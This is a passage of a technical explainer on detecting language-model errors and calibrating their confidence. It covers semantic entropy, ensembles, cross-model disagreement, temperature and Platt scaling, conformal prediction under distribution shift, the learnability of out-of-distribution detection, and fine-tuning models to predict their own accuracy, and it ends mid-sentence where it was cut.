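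The best-known test, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), sampled ten answers per question from six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real web searches and arithmetic. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698, and a probe on the final hidden state scored 0.687. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different collection. Semantic entropy avoids that problem because it isn't fitted to a calibration set, although a developer still has to choose the threshold that triggers a warning.

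Farquhar and colleagues also had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online. This comes closer than most tests to asking a model about topics with little training text. They broke the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Semantic entropy identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

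Grouping can go wrong. One model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much compute as sampling one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reduces this compute by training linear probes to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden states during a single answer, or even before the answer begins. These probes carried over to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness. That fits the earlier explanation for why correctness probes fail, because a spread of meanings is the same thing in every task. Developers can also use semantic entropy as a target when they train a model to state its confidence. But even a perfect prediction of semantic entropy would be zero for an error that the model always repeats.

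### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, and they say it doesn't suit consistent errors learned from training data. The share of errors it misses therefore depends on how common those consistent errors are. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers to each question that a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's most likely answer. Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so as models grew, while other errors became much rarer.

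They then tested how well several scores separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows their results averaged over four models and two question sets.

| Score | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |

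The score of 0.46 follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, because such an error has an entropy close to zero, the lowest value a right answer can have. The probe's decline is more informative, since it suggests that these errors also look more like right answers in the hidden states.

For the last row, Tan and colleagues had a second model read the question and the first model's answer, then trained another probe on the second model's hidden states. Much of the benefit may come from the second model knowing more. On one question set, a probe on the hidden states of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an AUROC of 0.874, and adding the Qwen model's own hidden states raised this only to 0.879. But second models with 3 billion parameters also helped a little.

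*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, measures more directly what semantic entropy misses by reporting the share of wrong answers for which all the samples fall into one group. The share ranges from 39 per cent on a set of ambiguous questions to 99 per cent on summaries of financial texts. No threshold on semantic entropy can catch these errors without flagging every answer. With GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on the study's seven datasets, far below the *Nature* results for older models.

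The highest shares are hard to interpret, partly because the datasets are small, with 30 to 200 examples each. Pawar and colleagues also group answers by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), so long summaries that differ in one figure may count as the same. On GPT-5.4's financial summaries, standard semantic entropy scored 0.49, while a version that keeps degrees of similarity scored 0.75, so the grouping had evidently hidden variation between the summaries. But the same version scored only 0.47 with the older GPT-4.1-mini, so coarse grouping can't explain every miss.

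Token probabilities catch some wrong answers even when all the samples agree. In these cases, Pawar and colleagues usually found more token-level uncertainty for wrong answers than for right ones. But depending on the dataset, 21 to 56 per cent of the wrong answers had less token-level uncertainty than the typical right answer, so neither method catches them.

Samples can also agree by chance. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.9, ten samples will all agree about 35 per cent of the time. More samples would reveal the model's uncertainty in that case, but not when the probability is close to 1.

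### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

Samples from one model can't show what a different training run would have produced. An ensemble can. It consists of several models, often of the same design and trained on the same data from different random seeds. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' probabilities, and the entropy of that prediction splits exactly into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement

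Suppose we pick a member at random to answer a question. The disagreement is how much information we gain about the answer by learning which member we picked. We gain none if the members make the same prediction, and a lot if they make opposite predictions. The table shows the calculation for three cases with two members and a yes-or-no question.

| Probability of "yes" from each member | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
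|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first two cases have the same total, but it is divided differently between disagreement and average entropy. Researchers usually interpret the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. On that reading, the members in the second row are predicting something like a fair coin toss.

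Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, explain why this can be wrong. The average entropy also includes any lack of knowledge that all the members share. Suppose the question is whether the village clerk was born before 1800. Models trained on the same text might all give a probability of 0.5, based on what the text says about other clerks. The split would then show no epistemic uncertainty, although one parish register would settle the question.

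Semantic entropy can also detect missing knowledge, although *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives it as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. In this derivation, "aleatoric" means only that the spread lies within one model's predictions. If that model's sampled answers give many different birth years for a person, the high semantic entropy is a correct warning sign. A developer who kept only the disagreement between models would lose that warning.

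Ravanbakhsh and colleagues examine how much of a model's missing knowledge ensembles detect. They start from the model's loss, the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability, and subtract an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members removes some of the remainder, and this part corresponds to their disagreement. The rest is error that the members share.

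Disagreement and shared error both shrink as models grow, but shared error shrinks faster. According to the fitted curves for pairs of Qwen models, making the models ten times larger reduces disagreement by about 24 per cent and shared error by about 47 per cent. Ensembles should therefore catch a growing share of what models don't know. This conclusion depends on an uncertain estimate of the unavoidable loss, and the results are averages over ordinary text rather than a test on obscure facts.

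At larger model sizes, disagreement was also better than entropy or a probe like that of Ahdritz and colleagues at identifying where a model's predictions could improve. Room for improvement was again measured against a stronger model, so facts that neither model could predict did not count.

### Cheaper substitutes for an ensemble

Kuhn and colleagues avoided ensembles because training several large models is usually too expensive. The alternatives start from a single trained model.

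Madras and colleagues' method, local ensembles, looks for ways in which a network could change without hurting its fit to the training data. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021), which uses the method, describes the trained network as a point in a flat basin. Training could have stopped elsewhere in the basin with the same loss, and the network might then have made different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Madras and colleagues compute a score as follows:

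1. Find the directions in which changing the parameters raises the training loss most steeply. These come from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.
2. For a new input, compute the gradient of the prediction, which records how strongly the prediction responds to each parameter.
3. Remove the part of the gradient that lies along the steep directions. The length of what remains is the score.

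Suppose a network has two parameters, and the loss is steep in the first and flat in the second. An input with gradient (3, 0.1) gets a score of only 0.1, because its prediction is sensitive mainly to the first parameter, which the training data have fixed. An input with gradient (0.5, 2) gets a score of 2, because the data leave the second parameter free.

On four small tabular datasets, these scores correlated at 0.50 to 0.87 with the actual disagreement among 20 networks. Photographs of faces were harder. Madras and colleagues trained a network to recognize men on pictures in which every man wore glasses and no woman did, then tested it on pictures that broke the pattern. They built four such tests with different attributes, and the networks got at least 90 per cent of the pattern-breaking pictures wrong. The better of two versions of the score detected these pictures with an AUROC of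 0.77 in the easiest test and 0.52 in the hardest.

Memory is the main obstacle to using the method on a language model. Each steep direction contains one number for each parameter, and the face experiments used 3,000 directions. For a model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, storing that many would take 42 terabytes. The method would also need to compute a gradient for every new question.

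*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) instead adds a small network, called an epinet, to a large one. The epinet also receives a random input, and each draw changes the prediction, so repeated draws can replace the members of an ensemble. The paper evaluates joint predictions, which give probabilities for pairs of labels on the same image. Suppose a network gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5. Two people labelling the image independently will often disagree if it is ambiguous, but they will agree if it is clear and the network just hasn't learned what it shows. A joint prediction can distinguish these cases, which the 0.5 alone cannot, because it includes the probability that the two labels match.

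On the ImageNet photo collection, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, while using fewer parameters than two of those networks. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) tests epinets when the kind of image changes, and also reports that they need only slightly more computation than the original network. The networks in these tests were ResNets, image classifiers that typically have tens of millions of parameters. Good joint predictions about photographs are weak evidence that the same design would work on a model that writes text.

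Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes ensembles of language models practical. It freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, two thin matrices of width 8 contain about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. A developer can train several sets of these additions, called adapters, on one frozen model. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) treats the adapters as samples from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over possible weights given the data, and computes the entropy split at every token. Adapters take little storage, but each one has to process the text to give its own prediction.

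These savings reduce diversity. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained models that read text character by character, splitting them into separate copies at different points in training. Copies that separated halfway disagreed about 63 per cent less than fully independent models. LoRA adapters trained on a late checkpoint disagreed a quarter to half as much as full copies that separated at the same point. By their formula, that is roughly 8 to 15 per cent of an independent ensemble's disagreement. They note that others report good diversity for LoRA ensembles in classification, but those reports compare the ensembles with fine-tuned copies of one model.

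These percentages understate how much the shared base model limits the detection of extrapolation. The adapters can disagree about what the fine-tuning data leave open, but they inherit nearly all their facts and default guesses from the same pretraining run.

### Comparing models from different developers

An ensemble can use models that other companies have already trained. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) used five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how similar a model's answers were to one another and to the other models' answers. Suppose a model always gives the same year, so its answers have a similarity of 1 to one another, but their average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.3. The model's own variation is 0, so the total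 uncertainty of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 comes entirely from disagreement between models.

This difference was especially useful for detecting confident errors. Among the 5 per cent of answers with the least variation within a model, wrong answers had significantly more disagreement between models than right ones. Hamidieh and colleagues also compared two answers from each of five models with ten answers from one model. On average, the five-model total had a higher AUROC on all ten tasks, by as much as 0.15 on questions that combine several facts. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o's answers, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

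Comparing models can also flag a correct answer, as when one model knows an obscure fact and four others guess. The method worked best on datasets where the models tended to get the same questions right and poorly on summaries, where many different answers are acceptable.

### Mistakes that models share

Comparing models can't expose an error they all make. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that similar pretraining data could make their method underestimate uncertainty, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often choose the same wrong answer. This tendency was stronger between more accurate models.

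*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a multiple-choice legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Multiple choice exaggerates agreement, because there are few wrong options and one of them is often especially tempting.

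Tan and colleagues' figure for free answers is much lower. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had repeated one. Comparing the two models could therefore have flagged about nine in ten of the errors that semantic entropy is bound to miss. But this is only one pair of models, and the Llama model is much larger and probably knew many of the answers. The figure also leaves out false alarms. For a typical group of models, the share of repeated errors that go undetected could lie almost anywhere between these two results.

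Agreement between models' forecasts is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. However, two forecasters who both sensibly gave an event a 30 per cent chance would have identical errors whether or not it happened, so a high correlation shows that asking a second model adds little, but doesn't show that the models share a false belief.

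More accurate models seem to agree more often when they are wrong, while Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that shared error shrinks faster than disagreement. Both can be true because they measure different things. Better models can give the right token more probability on average, and the few questions they still answer wrongly can be the ones that mislead every model.

A developer might try to reduce the problem by choosing models with different pretraining data, but companies disclose too little about their data to make this reliable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, and it identifies no publicly stated connection between the two models.

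## Turning a score into a probability, and what a change of data does to it

A reader can't tell from a semantic entropy of 0.9 or a Mahalanobis distance of 4 how likely an answer is to be wrong. Developers can convert such a score into a probability by using a calibration set, which is a set of questions whose correct answers they know. The conversion often requires fitting only one or two numbers. The resulting probabilities can be very accurate on questions like those in the calibration set and badly wrong on others.

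### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

A network that chooses between options computes a raw number for each, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the conversion. If the logits are z₁ to z_K, the adjusted probability of option k is

exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the top option has a probability of 0.84 at a temperature of T = 1, 0.63 at T = 2 and 0.98 at T = 0.5. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The order of the options stays the same, so the model's answers don't change.

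Platt scaling takes a single score z for an answer and fits two numbers, a and b. The adjusted probability that the answer is right is

1/(1 + e^(−(az + b)))

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that, with two options, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b set to 0. Including b matters when a model gives every answer a probability of 0.5 but is right only 30 per cent of the time. Its z is always 0, so no temperature can change the 0.5, but a b of −0.85 lowers it to 0.30. Platt scaling also suits free-text answers, which have no fixed list of options, because z can be any score, including a distance or a semantic entropy.

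Both methods need questions with known answers that the developer kept out of the model's training. Temperature scaling uses the correct option as the label, while Platt scaling uses whether the model's answer was right. An algorithm then finds the T, or the a and b, that make these labels most probable, without changing the network's weights.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that a single temperature was often sufficient. It reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent, and that of a network sorting news articles into 20 categories from 8.0 to 4.1 per cent. A more flexible method that fits a matrix raised the image classifier's ECE to 25.5 per cent, because it overfitted the small calibration set. Guo and colleagues state that all these results assume the training, calibration and test data come from the same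 distribution.

Neither method adds information about which answers are right, so if a score can't separate a known birth year from a guessed one, the adjusted score can't either. If a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

### One temperature for two topics

Suppose a model takes a quiz of yes-or-no questions, half on geography and half on local history, and gives each answer it chooses a probability of 0.8. It is right on 95 per cent of the geography questions and 60 per cent of the history questions, so it is underconfident on geography and overconfident on history.

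| Questions used to fit the temperature | Accuracy | Fitted temperature | Adjusted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography only | 95% | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| Local history only | 60% | 3.42 | 0.60 |
| Both | 77.5% | 1.12 | 0.775 |

The geography answers require a temperature below 1 and the history answers require one above 1, so no single temperature can calibrate both. A temperature fitted on both topics together brings the ECE for the whole quiz to zero, but leaves confidence 17.5 points too low on geography and 17.5 points too high on history. Platt scaling gives the same result, because the raw scores for the two topics are identical. Separate temperatures would solve the problem if the developer knew in advance which topics to separate and had labelled questions for each.

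### Listing answers instead of stating a probability

A developer can also fix an error rate in advance and let the model list as many answers as it needs to meet that rate. Conformal prediction is a family of methods for doing this. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction:

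1. Choose a score that is high when the model is badly wrong, such as 1 minus the probability it gives to the correct answer.
2. Compute this score for each of n calibration questions and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. For a tolerated error rate α, multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up. The score at that position is the cut-off.
4. For a new question, list every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

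With 19 calibration scores and a tolerated error rate of 10 per cent, the cut-off is the 18th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.85, the model lists every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For a question whose options have probabilities of 0.62, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.05, it lists the first two.

If the new question comes from the same pool as the 19 calibration questions, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. In 18 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the list contains the correct answer 90 per cent of the time. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model. It would hold even if the scores were random noise, but the lists would be too long to be useful. With fewer than nine calibration scores, the cut-off would lie beyond the largest score, so the model has to list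 every answer.

We can use the same reasoning to decide whether a model should answer at all. We take 19 questions that the model got wrong, sort them by its confidence, and let it answer a new question only if its confidence is above the 18th smallest value. A question that the model would get wrong then has a 10 per cent chance of getting through. This limits the share of errors that get through, not the share of given answers that are wrong. If the model would get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, about 40 of those errors get through. If only 160 right answers also get through, a fifth of the answers users see are wrong.

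The 90 per cent applies to all the lists taken together, so developers who let the model answer whenever its list contains a single option can't assume that 90 per cent of those answers will be right. If 60 of 100 lists contain one option, and all ten lists that omit the right answer are among them, only 50 of the 60 single answers are right, or 83 per cent.

### What the guarantee covers

If the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable, the list contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. This guarantee is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new question.

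By chance, a particular calibration set can produce a cut-off whose true rate is well below 90 per cent. With 19 scores and no ties, the true rate has about a one in twelve chance of being below 80 per cent. With 500 scores, it is typically within one or two percentage points of 90.

The average can also hide large differences between topics. If four questions in five are about geography and the rest are about local history, rates of 99 per cent on geography and 54 per cent on local history average 90 per cent. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score described above tends to miss the right answer too often for hard groups of questions and less often than allowed for easy ones. The guarantee therefore does not apply to any single question, or to obscure questions as a group.

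The guarantee can fail even on average if the questions change. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects, with a target of 90 per cent. All 16 open models fell well below the target on some pairs, and several fell at least slightly below it on more than half the pairs. The models date from the time of Llama 2, so the size of the shortfall may differ for current ones. However, the guarantee lapses for any model once the test questions are no longer exchangeable with the calibration questions.

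### Weighting the calibration questions

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives a correction for one kind of change, in which some types of question become more common and others rarer, but the relation between a question and its answer stays the same. The method weights each calibration question by the density of such questions in the new data divided by their density in the old data. If local history questions were 20 per cent of the calibration set and are 50 per cent of what users now ask, each one gets a weight of 2.5.

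The new question gets a weight by the same rule. Because nobody knows its correct answer, the method treats its score as infinite. It then divides each weight by the total and adds up these shares in order of score, smallest first. The cut-off is the score at which the sum reaches 1 − α. With 19 calibration scores and equal weights, each share is one twentieth, and the cut-off is again the 18th smallest score.

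The table shows two cases with 100 calibration questions. The effective number of questions is the square of the sum of the calibration weights, divided by the sum of their squares. This is a standard formula that Lin and colleagues also use.

| | Moderate change | Extreme change |
|---|---|---|
| History questions in the calibration set | 20 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| History questions among new ones | 50% | 95% |
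| Weight of a history question | 2.5 | 95 |
| Share taken by a new history question | 2.4% | 49% |
| Effective number of calibration questions | 64 | 1.1 |

In the extreme case, the new question takes up almost half the total weight, so the calibration scores can't reach 90 per cent and the cut-off is infinite. The model then lists every possible answer. The list is certain to include the right one, but the user learns only that the calibration set has too little evidence about this kind of question.

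If the calibration set comes from a source with no history questions, their old density is zero and the ratio has no finite value. *KMM-CP* (2026) formally states that the guarantee holds only if new questions never fall where the calibration distribution has zero probability. Reweighting geography questions cannot show how often the model is wrong about history, yet users most need a warning on topics missing from the calibration source.

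Lin and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier, because estimating densities directly from text isn't feasible. They convert each question into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, then train the classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives a calibration question a 75 per cent chance of being new, the question's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The method requires a batch of new questions, but not their answers.

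To avoid lists that contain every answer, Lin and colleagues replace the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. For every model in the MMLU test, this raised the median share of lists that included the correct answer and made the lists only modestly longer. But the exact guarantee no longer holds. The guaranteed rate becomes 90 per cent minus a term for how differently the scores behave on the two subjects, and developers can't compute that term without knowing the new answers.

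With the default setting of Lin and colleagues' method, the cut-off depends only on the relative sizes of the calibration weights. If the new questions are equally unlike every calibration question, all the weights are equally small, and the cut-off is the same as if nothing had changed. Lin and colleagues instead expect the method to become more cautious when all the weights are low.

Weighting can also miss gaps in the pretraining data. A question about an obscure village clerk and one about a famous politician may have nearly the same list of 384 numbers, so the classifier would give them similar weights even if users had switched entirely from politicians to clerks. Covariate shift also assumes that the error rate stays the same among questions with the same numbers. That assumption would fail here, because the model would make more errors on the questions about clerks.

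### Calibration measured under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large-scale comparison of how uncertainty methods for classifiers perform when the data change. Researchers now run similar tests on language models, usually by fitting a signal on one collection of questions and trying it on another. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to state their confidence, still describes calibration on unfamiliar tasks as challenging.

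*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a method that calibrates confidence without labelled answers. When the method was calibrated on mathematics problems in one group of languages and tested on problems in another, its ECE was 0.08 and its Brier score was 0.14, compared with 0.14 and 0.17 for raw token probabilities. An adjustment can therefore still help after the data changes, even though its formal guarantee no longer applies.

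Another version of the method, which uses token probabilities, had a low ECE when the calibration and test questions came from the same source. When the researchers fitted it on one collection of mathematics problems and tested it on another, it did worse than the raw token probabilities it was meant to improve. They suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between collections, which would make a conversion fitted to the first wrong for the second.

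Methods that change the model itself can fail in the same way. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trains models on one set of factual questions, PopQA, and tests them on another, TriviaQA, so that only the questions change and not the form of the answers. Label smoothing, which trains a model to leave a little probability for wrong answers, had a calibration error of up to 1.0, the highest possible. The paper's own method had the lowest error on two of the four models and was within 0.001 of the lowest on a third.

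A larger change of subject may also hurt adjustments made after training more than it hurts some alternatives. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a companion model that learned to estimate confidence on mathematics problems outperformed an adjustment made after training, and its lead grew substantially when the test moved to factual questions.

Like most published tests, these use questions that differ from the calibration set but are probably still covered by the pretraining data, because school mathematics and popular trivia are all over the internet.

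### Can a detector learn to recognize anything unfamiliar?

A developer could have the model decline any question unlike the calibration set. This requires a detector that recognizes unfamiliar inputs after learning only from familiar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when an algorithm is guaranteed to find a good detector. The algorithm sees examples from a familiar source, and its detector must then sort a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The algorithm succeeds if, given enough examples, its expected error gets as close as desired to the lowest that its type of detector can achieve. This must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources in a specified collection.

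If the collection contains every possible pair, no algorithm succeeds, because some inputs could have come from either source. In the earlier example of two bell curves, with familiar values centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, the best detector flags high values and has an AUROC of 0.92. If the unfamiliar curve is centred on −2 instead, that detector's AUROC is 0.08, and the best one flags low values. The familiar examples are the same in both cases, so the algorithm can't use them to choose between the two detectors. Flagging both extremes gives an AUROC of 0.86 in either case, and no detector can beat that in both, however many familiar examples the algorithm sees. The original theorem concerns error rates, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a version for AUROC.

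Ruling out overlap between the sources isn't enough, because a finite set of examples leaves gaps, and an input in a gap could belong to either source. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited complexity, which normally include neural networks of a fixed size. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that the problem remains even if the algorithm can choose any detector.

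Stronger restrictions make a guarantee possible. Suppose every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from all familiar ones. The detector can then accept any input within that distance of a familiar example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as it gets more examples. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible if the two sources don't overlap and either one has a sufficiently smooth density.

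For language models, these theorems rule out a detector that learns only from familiar text and is guaranteed to work on every kind of unfamiliar text. They don't show that a particular detector will fail on the questions people ask. Garov and Chaudhuri think it plausible that detectors work in practice because real data have helpful properties, such as a clear separation between sources.

That separation is doubtful for extrapolation, since the questions about the clerk and the politician may differ only in a name. The model's hidden states might separate them better, because some models have distinct features for known and unknown names, but researchers would have to measure the separation.

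Another condition, which seems easier to meet, is that the number of possible inputs is finite. Fang and colleagues show that for detectors built from large enough neural networks, learning with non-overlapping sources is possible exactly when this holds. Texts of limited length meet the condition, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens, so an algorithm that relied on finiteness alone might have to see nearly every familiar question in advance.

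The theorems also assume that the algorithm never sees an unfamiliar example, and they concern where an input comes from rather than whether the model can answer it. Developers can avoid both limits by asking a model thousands of questions, including some about events after its training cutoff, recording which answers are wrong, and training on the results. This approach offers no guarantee for kinds of question they didn't include, but they can measure how well the resulting signal predicts errors on kinds they held back from training.

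## Fine-tuning a model to predict its own accuracy

A developer who wants to train a confidence signal on a model's own mistakes usually proceeds as follows:

1. Ask the model many questions with known answers.
2. Mark its answers. A program can check the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test, and a stronger language model can grade free text.
3. Train the same model to predict the marks, either from the question alone or from the question and the answer together.

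If the model gives a wrong birth year for the village clerk, training lowers its predicted chance of answering that question correctly. The developer hopes that the prediction will also drop on questions about obscure clerks who aren't in the calibration set, and stay high for famous politicians. A correctness probe learns from the same kind of right-or-wrong marks but leaves the model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can change the model's hidden states in ways that make success easier to predict.

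### P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at Anthropic to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The true value for a question is the share of the model's sampled answers that are right, so it is 0.6 if 18 of 30 are. The input is only the question, and a value head (a small extra output layer) predicts P(IK) from the hidden state at the last token.

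The models learned to predict their success well on questions like those in the calibration set. After training on trivia, P(IK) also helped separate the arithmetic problems, programming tasks and word-prediction puzzles a model could solve from those it couldn't. But the probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks, so a developer could use them only to decide which answers to check first.

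P(IK) also rose when the researchers supplied a document that addressed a trivia question, or a useful hint for a math word problem, even though the training prompts contained only questions. A model that had learned only which topics it is good at wouldn't behave this way, because the document doesn't change the topic.

Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that a model could instead learn how hard a question is in general. To check, they compared two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own P(IK) than the other's, and each transferred slightly better when trained on its own results than on the other model's. These small differences suggest that P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but they don't show how much, because two models of similar ability probably know many of the same things.

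### A thousand marked answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, reported more useful transfer from a small calibration set. They used LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. The model reads a question and its own answer, then predicts whether the answer is right. The researchers took about 20,000 training questions from 16 existing collections and kept another 2,000 for temperature scaling.

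They compared three designs:

- **Probe.** A small network reads the last layer of the unchanged model.
- **LoRA.** The same small network reads the last layer, but training also adds low-rank adapters to the model.
- **LoRA with a prompt.** The prompt asks whether the answer is correct, and the adapted model responds with one of two tokens. The probabilities of these tokens give the confidence.

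The researchers tested the designs on MMLU, both in its usual multiple-choice form and without options, so that the model had to write its answer. On multiple choice, the probe alone beat methods that involve no training, but good results on written answers required adapters. With adapters, a thousand graded answers were enough to beat the baselines.

Fine-tuning can also distort a model, so Kapoor and colleagues penalized the fine-tuned model when its predictions differed from the original model's. Averaged over six models, this penalty lowered the ECE from 29.9 to 10.8 per cent but raised the AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. Even with the penalty, wrong answers received higher confidence than right ones in more than a quarter of comparisons.

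They report that the trained confidence estimates generalized to subjects and question types outside the calibration set. They also found that a capable model could learn to predict whether another model's answers were right without access to its internals. Kadavath and colleagues had linked this kind of confidence to self-knowledge. But if an outside model can also estimate it well, some of what training teaches must be about questions and answers in general.

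### What the training teaches

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what a model has learned when its confidence improves. They fine-tuned ten small open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on five variants of three multiple-choice datasets. They used MMLU-Pro, which has about 10,000 exam questions, with 4 and with 10 options. MedMCQA has over 100,000 medical questions with 4 options. They generated the third dataset themselves, and it has 120,000 arithmetic problems with 4 or 10 options.

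They held out whole topics for testing. A model trained on MedMCQA, for example, saw questions on surgery and pharmacology and was tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. The arithmetic test was multiplication by a one-digit number. Its training set included addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers and multiplication by larger numbers, so the arithmetic test was much closer to its training data than the medical test was.

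The researchers defined the original model's accuracy on a multiple-choice question as the probability it gave the right option. They added LoRA adapters and a linear probe on the last layer, and trained both to predict this accuracy before the model answers. Training made the adapted network unable to answer questions, so a developer would have to switch the adapters off to get an answer.

Before training, the researchers asked each model to write its chance of being right as a percentage. Across models and datasets, these percentages had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the average was 0.73, and the correlation rose for every model and dataset. This comparison exaggerates the effect of training because the later estimates came from a probe instead of a written percentage. Work on unmodified models shows that hidden states can contain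 information about errors that a model doesn't express in words.

#### Accuracy and output consistency

A correlation with accuracy doesn't show that confidence follows accuracy itself, since it could follow something that usually goes along with it. The obvious candidate is output consistency, which Yax and colleagues calculate as

output consistency = 1 − H / ln M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities. The result is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. The table shows three cases with four options.

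| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 for the right option, 0.01 for each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97 for one wrong option, 0.01 for each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 for every option | 0.25 | 0 |

A model's outputs are as consistent when it has firmly learned a mistake as when it has firmly learned a fact. Consistency is still a fair guide to a competent model's accuracy, because most of the answers that such a model gives consistently are right.

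The results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, show that trained confidence can follow either quantity:

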